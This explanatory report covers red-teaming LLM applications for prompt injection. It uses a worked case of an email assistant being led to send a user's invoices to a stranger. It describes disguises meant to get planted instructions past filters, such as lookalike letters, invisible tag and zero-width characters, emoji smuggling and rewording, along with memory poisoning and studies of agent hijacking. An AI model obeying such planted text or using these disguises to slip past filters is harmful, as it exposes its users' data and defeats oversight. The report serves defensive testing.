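# Red-teaming LLM applications for prompt injection: planted instructions, reworded text, emoji and invisible characters

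## What prompt injection is, and how text can be disguised

Prompt injection is text that makes a language-model application follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The term dates from 2022. The weakness belongs to applications more than to models, because it appears when a developer combines trusted instructions and other people's text in a single prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the fault to developers then treating the model's answer as though a firm boundary had kept the two apart. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. Red teams, people or programs authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, test for prompt injection by feeding an application such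 text and watching what it does.

Suppose Maria, who runs a small firm, asks an email assistant every morning for a summary of new mail. The assistant can open messages, look up contacts and send replies, which makes it an agent, a model that can act through tools. One morning the inbox holds a message from a stranger. Most of it is an enquiry about prices, but in one sentence the stranger asks whatever software is reading the message to send Maria's recent invoices to an outside address. Neither Maria nor the company that built the assistant asked for this. If the assistant sends the invoices, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection.

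### One sequence of tokens

To answer Maria, the application builds a prompt from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by Maria's request and then the text of the emails that a tool has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, or a comma. It computes a likely next token, appends it, and repeats. It writes both summaries and commands to the tool that sends mail this way.

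Developers use special markers to label each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool. The model should treat text with the tool label as information and never obey it. But it learned how to interpret these labels only in training, and nothing in the machinery enforces them. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the user's input separately so the database can never run that input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. According to David C, it has no "data" and no "instructions" inside it, only the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

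An LLM first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which does not mark whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. The word "send" gets the same embedding in a company's system prompt as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context which one to act on. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data, so that they differ from those of instructions from the first layer. This made planted instructions less successful but did not stop them all. Averaged over the models trained for the study, their success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These were small models without safety training, so the rates are weak evidence of how commercial products would perform.

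In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much ordinary role labels affect which role a model internally assigns to text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a role from a model's internal activity. The training text was identical for every role and only the label around it changed, so the probes could learn only the trace that a label leaves. They then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' words in the label for tool output. Even with that label, the probes gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88% in four open models, and "tool" never reached 20%. A stranger's sentence written the way a user writes therefore looks, inside the model, a lot like a request from the user. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the largest commercial ones behave the same way.

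Developers also train models to rank the roles. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for applying this ranking. The set of allowed answers starts as every answer the model could give. Each role, from the highest down, narrows the set to the answers that satisfy its instructions. If no answer in the set satisfies them, that role's instructions are ignored and the set stays the same. If $A_k$ is the set of answers that satisfy role $k$'s instructions and $R_k$ is the set still allowed after role $k$, then $R_k = R_{k-1} \cap A_k$, unless that intersection is empty, in which case $R_k = R_{k-1}$.

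A lower role therefore gets its way only where that is compatible with everything above it. This settles conflicts, and the email case shows why that may not be enough. "Summarise my mail" and "send out the invoices" do not contradict each other, since a response could do both. Read literally, the rule lets the stranger's instruction stand unless the system prompt has already forbidden the assistant to act on what it finds in messages. (OpenAI does class tool output as untrusted, and in practice the higher roles usually set limits of that sort.)

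Models also learn this ranking only through training, which doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. Extra training on such conflicts raised how often GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests. That is a real gain, but the ranking is still less reliable than a parameterised query.

### Who plants the instruction

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the person using the application typed in the attack, which is still called direct injection. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's public examples page, for jobs such as correcting grammar, and added short handwritten attacks as the user's input. They distinguished two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the application abandon its job and print a chosen sentence. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to make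 it reveal the system prompt. Goal hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts when the chosen sentence was hostile and up to 70% when it was harmless, while prompt leaking succeeded in up to 23.6%. The weakest GPT-3 model in the comparison was hijacked 13.8% of the time and the most capable one 58.6%, perhaps because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's instructions. All of these models are long obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest.

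Maria's stranger never touches the assistant. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described this situation in *Not what you've signed up for* and called it indirect injection. The attacker puts the instruction into content that the application will read, such as a web page, a file or an email. They argued that an application which retrieves outside text "blurs the line" between data and instructions, so that reading an untrusted page becomes something like running an untrusted program. An attacker who plants a web page has to wait for a search to turn it up, but can send an email straight to the target. In one demonstration, a mock email assistant built on GPT-4 read a message, looked through the address book and sent the injected text to the contacts in it. They also noticed that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden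 prompts but accepted the same prompts from a web page. These demonstrations on early 2023 systems showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

Some cases are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues mention text that a user copies from a hostile website and pastes into a chatbot without reading it closely. This is direct injection in the sense that the user enters the text, although the user is the victim.

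A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt meant to make a model break its own safety rules, whichever application it runs in. The stranger's instruction breaks no safety rule, because sending invoices by email is a normal task for an email assistant. The only thing wrong with the instruction is who gave it. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still send Maria's invoices away. An injected text may also contain a jailbreak, and not all researchers define these categories in the same way. Perez and Ribeiro treat prompt leaking as a kind of prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues list the extraction of system prompts separately from both injection and jailbreaks. Success rates from different studies may therefore measure different things under the same name.

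### What the person, the filter and the model each receive

So far the stranger's sentence has been plainly visible. Maria might spot it and delete the message, or a filter (a program or classifier that allows or blocks text before or after the model handles it) might detect the wording. An attacker who expects either may disguise the sentence, and most disguises depend on how computers store text.

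Unicode is the standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to every character in nearly all the world's writing systems. A font supplies the glyph, which is the shape on the screen. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its principles, states that the standard encodes characters and leaves their appearance to fonts and display software. Several code points may look like one character, such as a letter followed by an accent. Some code points have no glyph and only control how the display software treats neighbouring characters.

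A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, the chunks that the model works on. It uses the stored character codes, not the text's appearance on screen. A familiar word usually becomes one or two tokens, but the same word with a foreign letter or an invisible character in the middle may break into several unfamiliar ones.

The stranger's email arrives as a string of code points. Maria's mail program displays the string as glyphs and leaves out any code points that have none. The filter works on the string itself, perhaps after tidying it, and if the filter is a small language model, it also splits the text with its own tokeniser. The assistant's model uses yet another tokeniser. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, reports from its own testing that models and the programming environments around them can interpret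 the same sequence of characters in dramatically different ways. An attacker looks for text that the person and the filter let pass but the model still interprets as intended. A disguise that confuses the model as much as the filter doesn't help the attacker, so testing the filter alone cannot show that an attack works.

Attackers can hide text from human readers without using unusual characters. Job candidates have put hidden instructions for recruiters' software in their CVs, and a web page can contain text in a comment that the browser never displays. The hidden words are ordinary text, and a filter that reads the stored text receives all of them.

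### Lookalike letters and characters that do not show

Lookalike letters exist because Unicode encodes characters rather than shapes. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical in most fonts, but they have different code points because they belong to different alphabets, and Russian text needs the Cyrillic one. If the stranger swaps a few such letters into the invoice sentence, Maria sees nothing odd, but a filter searching for one of the altered words no longer finds it. Fraudsters were using the same trick in domain names and account names long before language models. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes ways to detect such abuse, and the Consortium maintains a list of confusable characters. paultendo counts 6,565 entries in that list in a personal blog post, *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. The standard check converts each of two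 strings to a "skeleton", in which lookalike characters share one form, and compares the skeletons.

The other three kinds are invisible characters, which don't appear on screen but remain in the text that a program receives. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes the legitimate uses of all three.

Zero-width characters affect the layout of text but take up no space. The zero width space marks where a word or line may break in languages that do not put visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. The zero width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect, which matters for correct Persian and for several Indian scripts. Attackers usually use these characters to split words. A word with one in the middle still looks whole to a person, but a program that searches for an exact match will miss it.

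The Unicode Consortium introduced tag characters so that plain text could carry invisible labels stating its language. It found the scheme complicated and unnecessary and withdrew its approval, but later revived the characters for emoji flags. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by tag characters that spell out the region. Tag characters can interrupt a visible word, but they can also spell out a whole invisible sentence. The standard describes them as expressing only tag values, "never textual content itself", and expects software that has no use for them to skip them by a trivial rule. Language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, don't skip them this way, and AWS reports that they can read and act on what the tags spell. In AWS's example, a user asks an email assistant to summarize a message that looks ordinary, and the assistant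 might also carry out a destructive command hidden in it. AWS presents this as a scenario and gives no success rate.

Variation selectors control which version of the preceding character is displayed. They can make a symbol appear as a colourful emoji or as plain black type, and they can select variant forms of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. A selector has an effect only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium has approved. Anywhere else, display software should ignore it and show nothing, so these characters can also carry hidden content.

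Deleting every invisible character may do little harm in an English-language inbox, but it would damage Persian spelling and turn the Scottish flag emoji into a black flag.

### Three different "emoji attacks"

The phrase "emoji attack" refers to three techniques that have little in common. In the simplest, the stranger replaces words such as "send" or "money" with emoji, or scatters emoji through the sentence, hoping that a filter trained on ordinary prose will not detect the request. Maria could see every symbol and probably guess the meaning, and the attack depends on the model interpreting it correctly too.

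"Emoji smuggling" can also mean attaching invisible characters to an emoji, as in *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs*, a blog post by the security company FireTail. The emoji's own meaning is irrelevant, because the attack depends on whether the application keeps the hidden characters and whether the model can interpret them. For a defender, it therefore belongs with tag characters rather than with messages written in emoji.

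In the remaining use, the attacker's goal is to make the model produce an emoji. One training task in *IH-Challenge* has a higher-ranked instruction that forbids emoji, and the attacker tries to get the model to use one. The attack text itself may contain no emoji. Researchers like such goals because the outcome is harmless and a short program can check it. A high success rate on this kind of task shows that attackers can get the model to break a formatting rule, but it is not evidence that emoji get past filters.

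### Rewording, and poisoned documents

Synonym substitution changes the words of an attack but keeps their meaning. For example, "Forward the invoices" becomes "pass the bills along". Every character is ordinary, and Maria, the filter and the model all receive the same text, so character cleaning won't help. The technique works against filters that have learned particular phrases. David C warns developers against lists of banned phrases because an attacker can keep rephrasing indefinitely. A filter that judges meaning should do better, but how much better has to be measured. A clumsy synonym may also make the instruction too unclear for the model to act on.

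Document poisoning means planting false information or instructions in documents that an application will retrieve or read. This is broader than indirect injection, which requires an instruction. If the stranger's email only states a wrong account number for a supplier, and the assistant repeats it in the summary, the stranger has poisoned a document without giving any instruction. The invoice sentence is both poisoning and injection.

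Training data poisoning happens earlier, while a developer is still building the model. The attacker adds examples to the training data that change the model itself, possibly by creating a backdoor activated by a trigger. The change is then present in every application that uses the model. Greshake and colleagues compare their attack with such backdoors and point out that theirs requires much less technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. Document poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so deleting the stranger's email normally ends the attack, unless the assistant has a memory. In one demonstration, a mock assistant saved part of the injected text in its long-term notes, behaved normally after a reset, and came under the attacker's control again when the user asked it to read the notes back.

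## How a red-team exercise is planned and scored

A tester would learn little from sending Maria's assistant a single test email. If the assistant did not follow the email's planted instruction, the tester would not know whether the filter had blocked the message, the model had read it and declined, or the assistant had never opened it. The same email might also work on another attempt, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Red teams therefore plan an exercise in stages and count successes over many trials.

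OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers red-team exercises from scoping to retest. It offers practitioners' advice, mostly as checklists, and OWASP calls it an introductory primer. A successor, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, came out in mid-2026. OWASP describes it on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page as a method in eight phases. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers plan and scope the work, gather information about the target, map its inputs, attack it, check whether a compromise lasts or spreads, measure the damage, report, and then help fix what they found.

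*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. It contains lessons and case studies but no success rates, so it is more useful for planning an exercise than for estimating risk.

### Permission, scope and a map of the inputs

A red team needs permission before it sends anything, because sending the same emails without it would be an attack. The scope lists the systems the team will test, the kinds of test it will run and what it must leave alone. OWASP also recommends rules of engagement that cover the test environment, approved tools, data handling, emergency procedure and how to undo any damage. For Maria's assistant, the team could sensibly use a copy of the application with an invented inbox, invented invoices and an outside address that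 the testers own. If a company has many AI applications, OWASP recommends starting with those that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions.

Next the team maps every place where untrusted text enters. Besides the body of the stranger's message, the assistant may read subject lines, senders' display names, attachments, calendar invitations, web pages behind links, and its own saved notes. For each route, the team records which software handles the text before the model receives it, because a filter may cover only the chat box, as Bing Chat's apparently did in 2023. The team should also map where output leaves the application. OWASP tells testers to check how the application displays formatted output, because a summary containing a hostile link can do harm even if the assistant cannot send email.

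A team that tests only prompts will miss attack routes that don't involve one. In one of the Microsoft cases, a video-processing application used an outdated component that could have let an attacker access internal systems with a malicious video file.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Success rates depend heavily on what the team assumes about the attacker. In a black-box test, the testers know only what an outsider could find out. In a grey-box test, they also get some inside information, such as the system prompt. An assumed-breach test assumes that one defence has already failed, for instance that a stranger's email has already passed the filter. OWASP thinks grey-box and assumed-breach tests may be more valuable for applications that are deeply integrated into a business.

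The result of a red-team exercise can depend heavily on how the attackers prepare. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on AgentDojo, an open framework from ETH Zurich that simulates workplaces with email, files and other tools. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the user tasks to develop attacks for this particular model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The 11% figure alone would have badly understated the agent's vulnerability, though the model is old and the 81% figure is not evidence about current ones.

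The team must also decide which outcomes count as harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from these outcomes and working backwards to the ways each could happen, because teams that start from a favourite attack are less likely to find anything that matters. For each finding, their scheme records the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques used, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Their example is an assistant much like Maria's. The actor is a scammer, and the technique is an email with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling system instructions from user data, and the impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

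Separating weakness from impact helps in planning repairs. The weakness in this example may have no complete fix, but the company could reduce the impact by having the assistant remove links from its summaries.

Each outcome also needs its own score, because some do more harm than others. For Maria, a 5% chance of losing the invoices is worse than a 50% chance of an odd sentence in the summary. CAISI tested five injected tasks, which included sending a harmless email to an untrusted address, running a malicious program, and copying and deleting the user's files to demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and the average doesn't show whether those were the harmless ones.

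### Trials by hand and by machine

Much academic work on attacks uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal numbers and indicate how to change a text to make the attack more effective. This takes a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple handwritten techniques often work as well or better, and that the most effective attacks combine weaknesses in several parts of an application. They recommend trying simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

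They also advise matching the test to the model. A large model may understand an encoded instruction that a small one cannot read, in which case testing the small model with it is probably a waste of effort. The same check is worth making for any disguise in this report, because a model's failure to obey text it cannot understand is not evidence of good judgement.

Automated tools do the repetitive work. Microsoft's open-source framework, PyRIT, supplies stock test prompts, varies them, sends them to the application, runs multi-step attacks and scores the responses, often using another language model. This lets a team test many more combinations than people could by hand, and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. People still choose which outcomes to test for, invent attacks specific to the application, and judge results that need expert knowledge. If an automated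 run finds nothing, this mainly shows that the techniques in the tool's library did not work within the number of tries allowed.

To help detect attacks, OWASP recommends tamper-proof logs of every prompt at every stage, including before and after the application adds retrieved text. A red team needs these logs just as much. Without them, the team can tell that a trial failed but not at which stage.

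### Four links in a chain

For the stranger to get the invoices, the assistant has to read the email, the filter has to let the text through, the model has to obey it, and the resulting action has to go through. Write these events as $R$, $F$, $O$ and $A$. The probability that a single attempt succeeds is then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(R)\,P(F \mid R)\,P(O \mid R,F)\,P(A \mid R,F,O).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The third factor, for example, is the probability that the model obeys the text given that the application has read it and the filter has let it through. With invented figures, the chain might look like this:

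| Link | Probability | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The application reads the planted text | 0.5 | How often a search or inbox check brings it up |
| The filter lets it through | 0.3 | Filter miss rate |
| The model obeys it | 0.1 | Compliance rate |
| The action goes through | 0.8 | Share of attempted actions that permissions and confirmation steps allow |

The end-to-end success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result in the whole application, is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.012, or 1.2%. In direct injection, the first step is practically certain to succeed.

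Most studies measure only one or two links. Since no factor can exceed 1, the end-to-end rate can't exceed any single factor. A filter miss rate of 90% therefore shows only that the end-to-end rate is at most 90%, and it might be zero if the model obeys none of what gets through. A compliance rate of 1% is more informative because it limits success to about 1% of such attempts, whatever the filter does, provided the researchers measured compliance on the same texts that get past the filter.

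Multiplying the filter's miss rate by the rate at which the model follows the attacks that get through is valid only if both rates come from the same attacks, which matters most for disguised text. Suppose a filter misses 10% of plainly worded attacks and the model follows 40% of those, so 4% succeed. A disguise raises the filter's miss rate to 90%, but the disguised text is so hard for the model to interpret that it follows only 2% of the attacks that get through. The combined success rate falls to 1.8%, so the disguise makes the attack less effective. Multiplying the 90% from a study of filters by the 40% from a study of models would wrongly give 36%.

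### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. At $p$ = 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 39%. At the 1.2% in the example above, it is 70%.

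By the same arithmetic, a short run of failures doesn't show that an attack rarely works. OWASP gives the example of flagging a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it succeeds after 15 attempts. But 15 failures in a row are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 18%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a team would need about 600 independent attempts, all of them failures.

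Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose Maria's filter is an ordinary program that gives the same text the same verdict every time. If it blocks the stranger's email once, it will block all 100 copies. With a 30% miss rate, three texts in ten always pass and the others never do, so only the outcomes at the remaining links can change between attempts. The probability of at least one success in 100 identical emails is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.96^100), or about 29%, compared with 70% from the formula for independent attempts. In general, when some attacks are easier than others, repeating each one raises the average success rate more slowly than the formula predicts from the average $p$.

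CAISI observed this in the five tasks described above, where average success rose from 57% to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have reached practically 100%. Even an attack that worked one time in ten would succeed at least once in 25 tries 93% of the time, so some attacks must have had almost no chance of working, however often the team repeated them.

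Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who sees one attempt fail can change the next, and such adaptive attacks may do much better than repetition. The defender may also learn, for example by blocking the sender after the third strange email. The formula is a useful reference point, but a red team that wants to know what 100 attempts would achieve has to make 100 attempts under realistic conditions.

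The number of attempts therefore belongs beside every success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, one with a success rate of 89% and the other with 31%. The first method got 392 responses for each request, and a program picked out the most promising one for scoring. The second got a single response. A request with a 1% chance per response would yield at least one success in 392 about 98% of the time, so the comparison reveals little about which method is better. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, call for researchers to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise a team can keep going until it succeeds and report only that it did. (The public competitions covered later in this report have their own ways of counting attempts.)

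### Judging by program, by model and by person

When the harmful outcome is an action, a short program can usually decide whether the attack succeeded in each trial. It checks the log for an email to the outside address with the invoices attached, and gives the same result every time. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, uses programs to check the agent's tool calls and the emails it sent. It scores the attack separately from the user's own task, since an agent can write Maria a good summary and still send the invoices away.

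Programs are unreliable at scoring free text. A keyword search will count a response as a successful attack even if it mentions the word innocently. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports this problem with simple keyword matching, and also found that model judges often mistook legitimate one-word answers such as "yes" for signs of an attack. Its fix for the benchmark with those short answers was a stricter program that matched whole words and required enough of them to appear.

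A language model can judge outcomes that no keyword captures, such as whether a summary has been slanted in a supplier's favour. Researchers have found ways to limit the effect of its mistakes. *Beyond Instruction Override* shows the model only the relevant text, such as the body of one email, asks it a single yes-or-no question three times, and takes the majority answer. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate Android phones, uses a program to check the phone's final state and a model only for runs that this check leaves unclear. An expert independently judged 76 of those unclear runs and agreed with the model on 70 (92.1%). Most of the six disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted text before it stopped, so this first link in the chain can be the hardest to establish afterwards.

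Raw agreement of this kind can mislead. If two judges each call 95% of trials failures, purely at random, they will still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *AdversaBench* (2026), which used a panel of three model judges, found that high raw agreement could go with a kappa near zero when nearly all the verdicts were the same. Prompt injection tests often have such lopsided results, because most attempts fail.

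Human judges are the usual standard, but they also disagree with one another. *ASPI* (2026) compared two model judges and three human raters on 200 samples from injection tests. In one of the harder conditions, agreement (kappa) was 0.911 between the models, 0.873 between models and people, and 0.801 among the people. The models may agree partly because they have similar tendencies, so their higher kappa does not show that they judge better. People are also slow and expensive. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges adequate for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but relied on specialists for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity.

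Other results are much less favourable to model judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that their accuracy fell close to chance when the attacks or the models under test differed from those used to validate the judges. In that study, the judges had to decide how harmful a strange or garbled response was. "Did this email contain an invoice?" is an easier question, which probably explains much of the difference from *ASPI*. Judges also have to read text that an attacker may have influenced. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that such text can manipulate the verdict, and that the wording of the judge's instructions strongly affects how easily this happens. Showing the judge only one extracted field reduces the opportunity for manipulation but does not remove it.

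Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what judging errors do to a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

They describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of error on them. The effect is worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1.2%, as in the chain above, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures as successes would report 6%, five times the real rate, and more than four in five of its reported successes would be mistakes. A red team that expects a low rate should check every reported success by hand, along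 with a sample of the failures.

### The undisguised control

To test disguised text, a red team also needs to try the same instruction in plain words, with the same application, number of attempts and judge. Suppose the team hides the invoice request in invisible characters and it works 20% of the time. If the plain request also works 20% of the time, the invisible characters did not raise the success rate, although they may still keep Maria from noticing the request. If the plain request never works, the disguise is probably getting the request past a defence. If neither version works, the model may be refusing the request itself, and the team has learned little about the disguise.

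Researchers can easily underestimate how often the plain version of an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. With 50 attempts per request and a setting that made the answers more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88%, with a similar number of attempts but a slightly different judge. Most of an elaborate method's apparent success may therefore come from repeated attempts. Llama 2 is an old model and these were jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies to disguised injections.

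A second useful control is harmless text in the same disguise. If the filter blocks a disguised lunch invitation as often as a disguised request for invoices, it is detecting the characters rather than the instruction. That may be acceptable for tag characters in an English-language inbox, but blocking joiners in Persian mail would cause a high false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts that a filter blocks).

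### Severity, disclosure and retest

OWASP suggests four levels of severity. Critical findings need immediate attention, high ones rapid repair, medium ones a planned repair, and low ones only a record. The level should reflect both harm and likelihood, including how many attempts an attacker could make. An attack that steals every invoice but succeeds only once in 200 attempts may deserve a higher rating than one that spoils the format of every summary. Each entry in the team's report sets out the test, the evidence, the impact and a recommended repair. Before testing starts, the team should agree who hears about a critical finding and how quickly.

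At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. If the weakness is in another company's model or component, security researchers normally tell that company privately and give it time to respond before they publish. The exact attack text usually stays in a restricted part of the report because it may also work on other products.

After the repair, the team tests again. According to NeuralTrust, the 2026 manual pairs every confirmed attack with a way of detecting it and adds the attack to the automatic tests that run whenever developers change the application. These tests catch a repair that later stops working, but they don't show that the repair was broad enough, since a filter may recognise the stranger's exact sentence and miss a paraphrase. A proper retest therefore includes new attacks on the same weakness, as well as ordinary mail to check that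 the assistant is still useful to Maria.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and warn that a fix can introduce new risks. They do not expect this process to make a model secure. They argue that developers must assume a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and should aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth.

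## Controlled tests of filters on disguised and reworded text

Companies that want to make their assistants harder to attack often start with a filter, because adding one requires no change to the model. Filters are also easy to test, since researchers can run a set of attacks and a set of harmless texts through the filter and count how many of each it blocks. But such a test measures only the filter, and an attack that gets past it may still fail against the model.

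### From text to score to decision

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained several prompt injection filters, one of them simple enough to inspect. It splits a message into words and two-word phrases, gives each a value that is higher for rarer phrases, multiplies that value by a weight learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. Words that are common in attacks tend to get large weights, such as 5.2 for "disregard", 5.1 for "system" and 4.1 for "hidden". If the total is $z$, the score is

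$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1.

Most newer filters are small language models, which use context as well as vocabulary, but they also produce a score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a filter that computes one raw number for "safe" as its next word and another for "unsafe", and uses the difference as $z$.

The filter blocks a message if $p$ reaches a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also blocks more harmless mail. To measure both effects, researchers count the attacks blocked ($TP$), the attacks missed ($FN$), the harmless texts blocked ($FP$) and the harmless texts passed ($TN$). From these they calculate

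$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Recall is the share of attacks caught, or 1 minus the filter miss rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

It is high only if both are high.

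Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared two public filters on the kind of text that applications retrieve from documents. The filter from the security company ProtectAI caught 88.8% of attacks and blocked 7.0% of the harmless texts. One from Meta caught 90.0% of attacks but blocked 69.0% of the harmless texts.

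Another problem with F1 is that it depends on how common attacks are in the test set, because precision does. In Shire and Kim's test set, 53% of the texts are attacks, a far higher share than in Maria's inbox.

### Seven filters and 405 disguised attacks

PIDS-Bench contains 35,000 English texts for training and testing, a little over half of them attacks. The attacks come mostly from public datasets, with some that a language model paraphrased from real examples. The harmless texts are paraphrases of ordinary chatbot requests. Shire and Kim kept all variants of an original text on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that no filter would get credit for recognising a near copy. They held back 3,918 texts as a general test set, and built five further sets to stress the filters in particular ways:

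- 1,472 harmless texts that resemble attacks, for example because they discuss computer security
- 405 attacks with a disguise at character level
- 2,000 texts, half of them attacks, in the language of medicine, law, finance or programming
- 1,998 texts in unusual formats, again half of them attacks
- 2,297 texts with a more even mix of attack types

Shire and Kim tested seven filters. Their own three were the word-weighting filter described above and two fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and the stronger DeBERTa-v3-FT. The other four were outside filters, which they ran as released. ProtectAI's filter and DeBERTa-PI are specifically for prompt injection, while Shire and Kim class Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B as broader safety filters.

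On the general test set, the three in-house filters had F1 scores between 0.966 and 0.988. They also caught 96.5 to 98.8% of the disguised attacks, but this shows only that a filter can learn to handle kinds of disguise that appear in its training data. The training data contained all three kinds used in these attacks: digits in place of letters, lookalike letters and zero-width characters.

The outside filters had not trained on this benchmark, so their results are more interesting:

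| Filter | Recall, general test set | Recall, disguised attacks | False-positive rate, harmless security-related prompts from public corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% | 8.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 23.7% |

Three of the four filters caught a larger share of the disguised attacks than of attacks in general. This doesn't show that disguise makes an attack easier to catch, because the test didn't compare the same attacks in plain words and in disguise. The 405 disguised attacks may have blunter wording than the rest. By Shire and Kim's count of matching text, all 405 also belong to the general test set, so the first column includes them too, though removing them would change each figure by less than two percentage points. With only 405 attacks, chance alone could move the figures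 in the second column by two to five points in either direction.

Recall didn't collapse on the disguised attacks, which suggests they were still recognisable. This counts against the idea that a few odd characters are enough to defeat any filter. Most of the sentence probably remains readable in such attacks, which leaves the filter enough text to detect them.

DeBERTa-PI's 97.0% deserves little credit in any case, given that it also blocked 82.5% of the harmless security-related prompts.

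### A study that seems to disagree

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, found ways past all six filters they tested, but these worked much more often on some filters than on others. Both studies tested ProtectAI's filter, so the choice of filters cannot fully explain the difference between their results.

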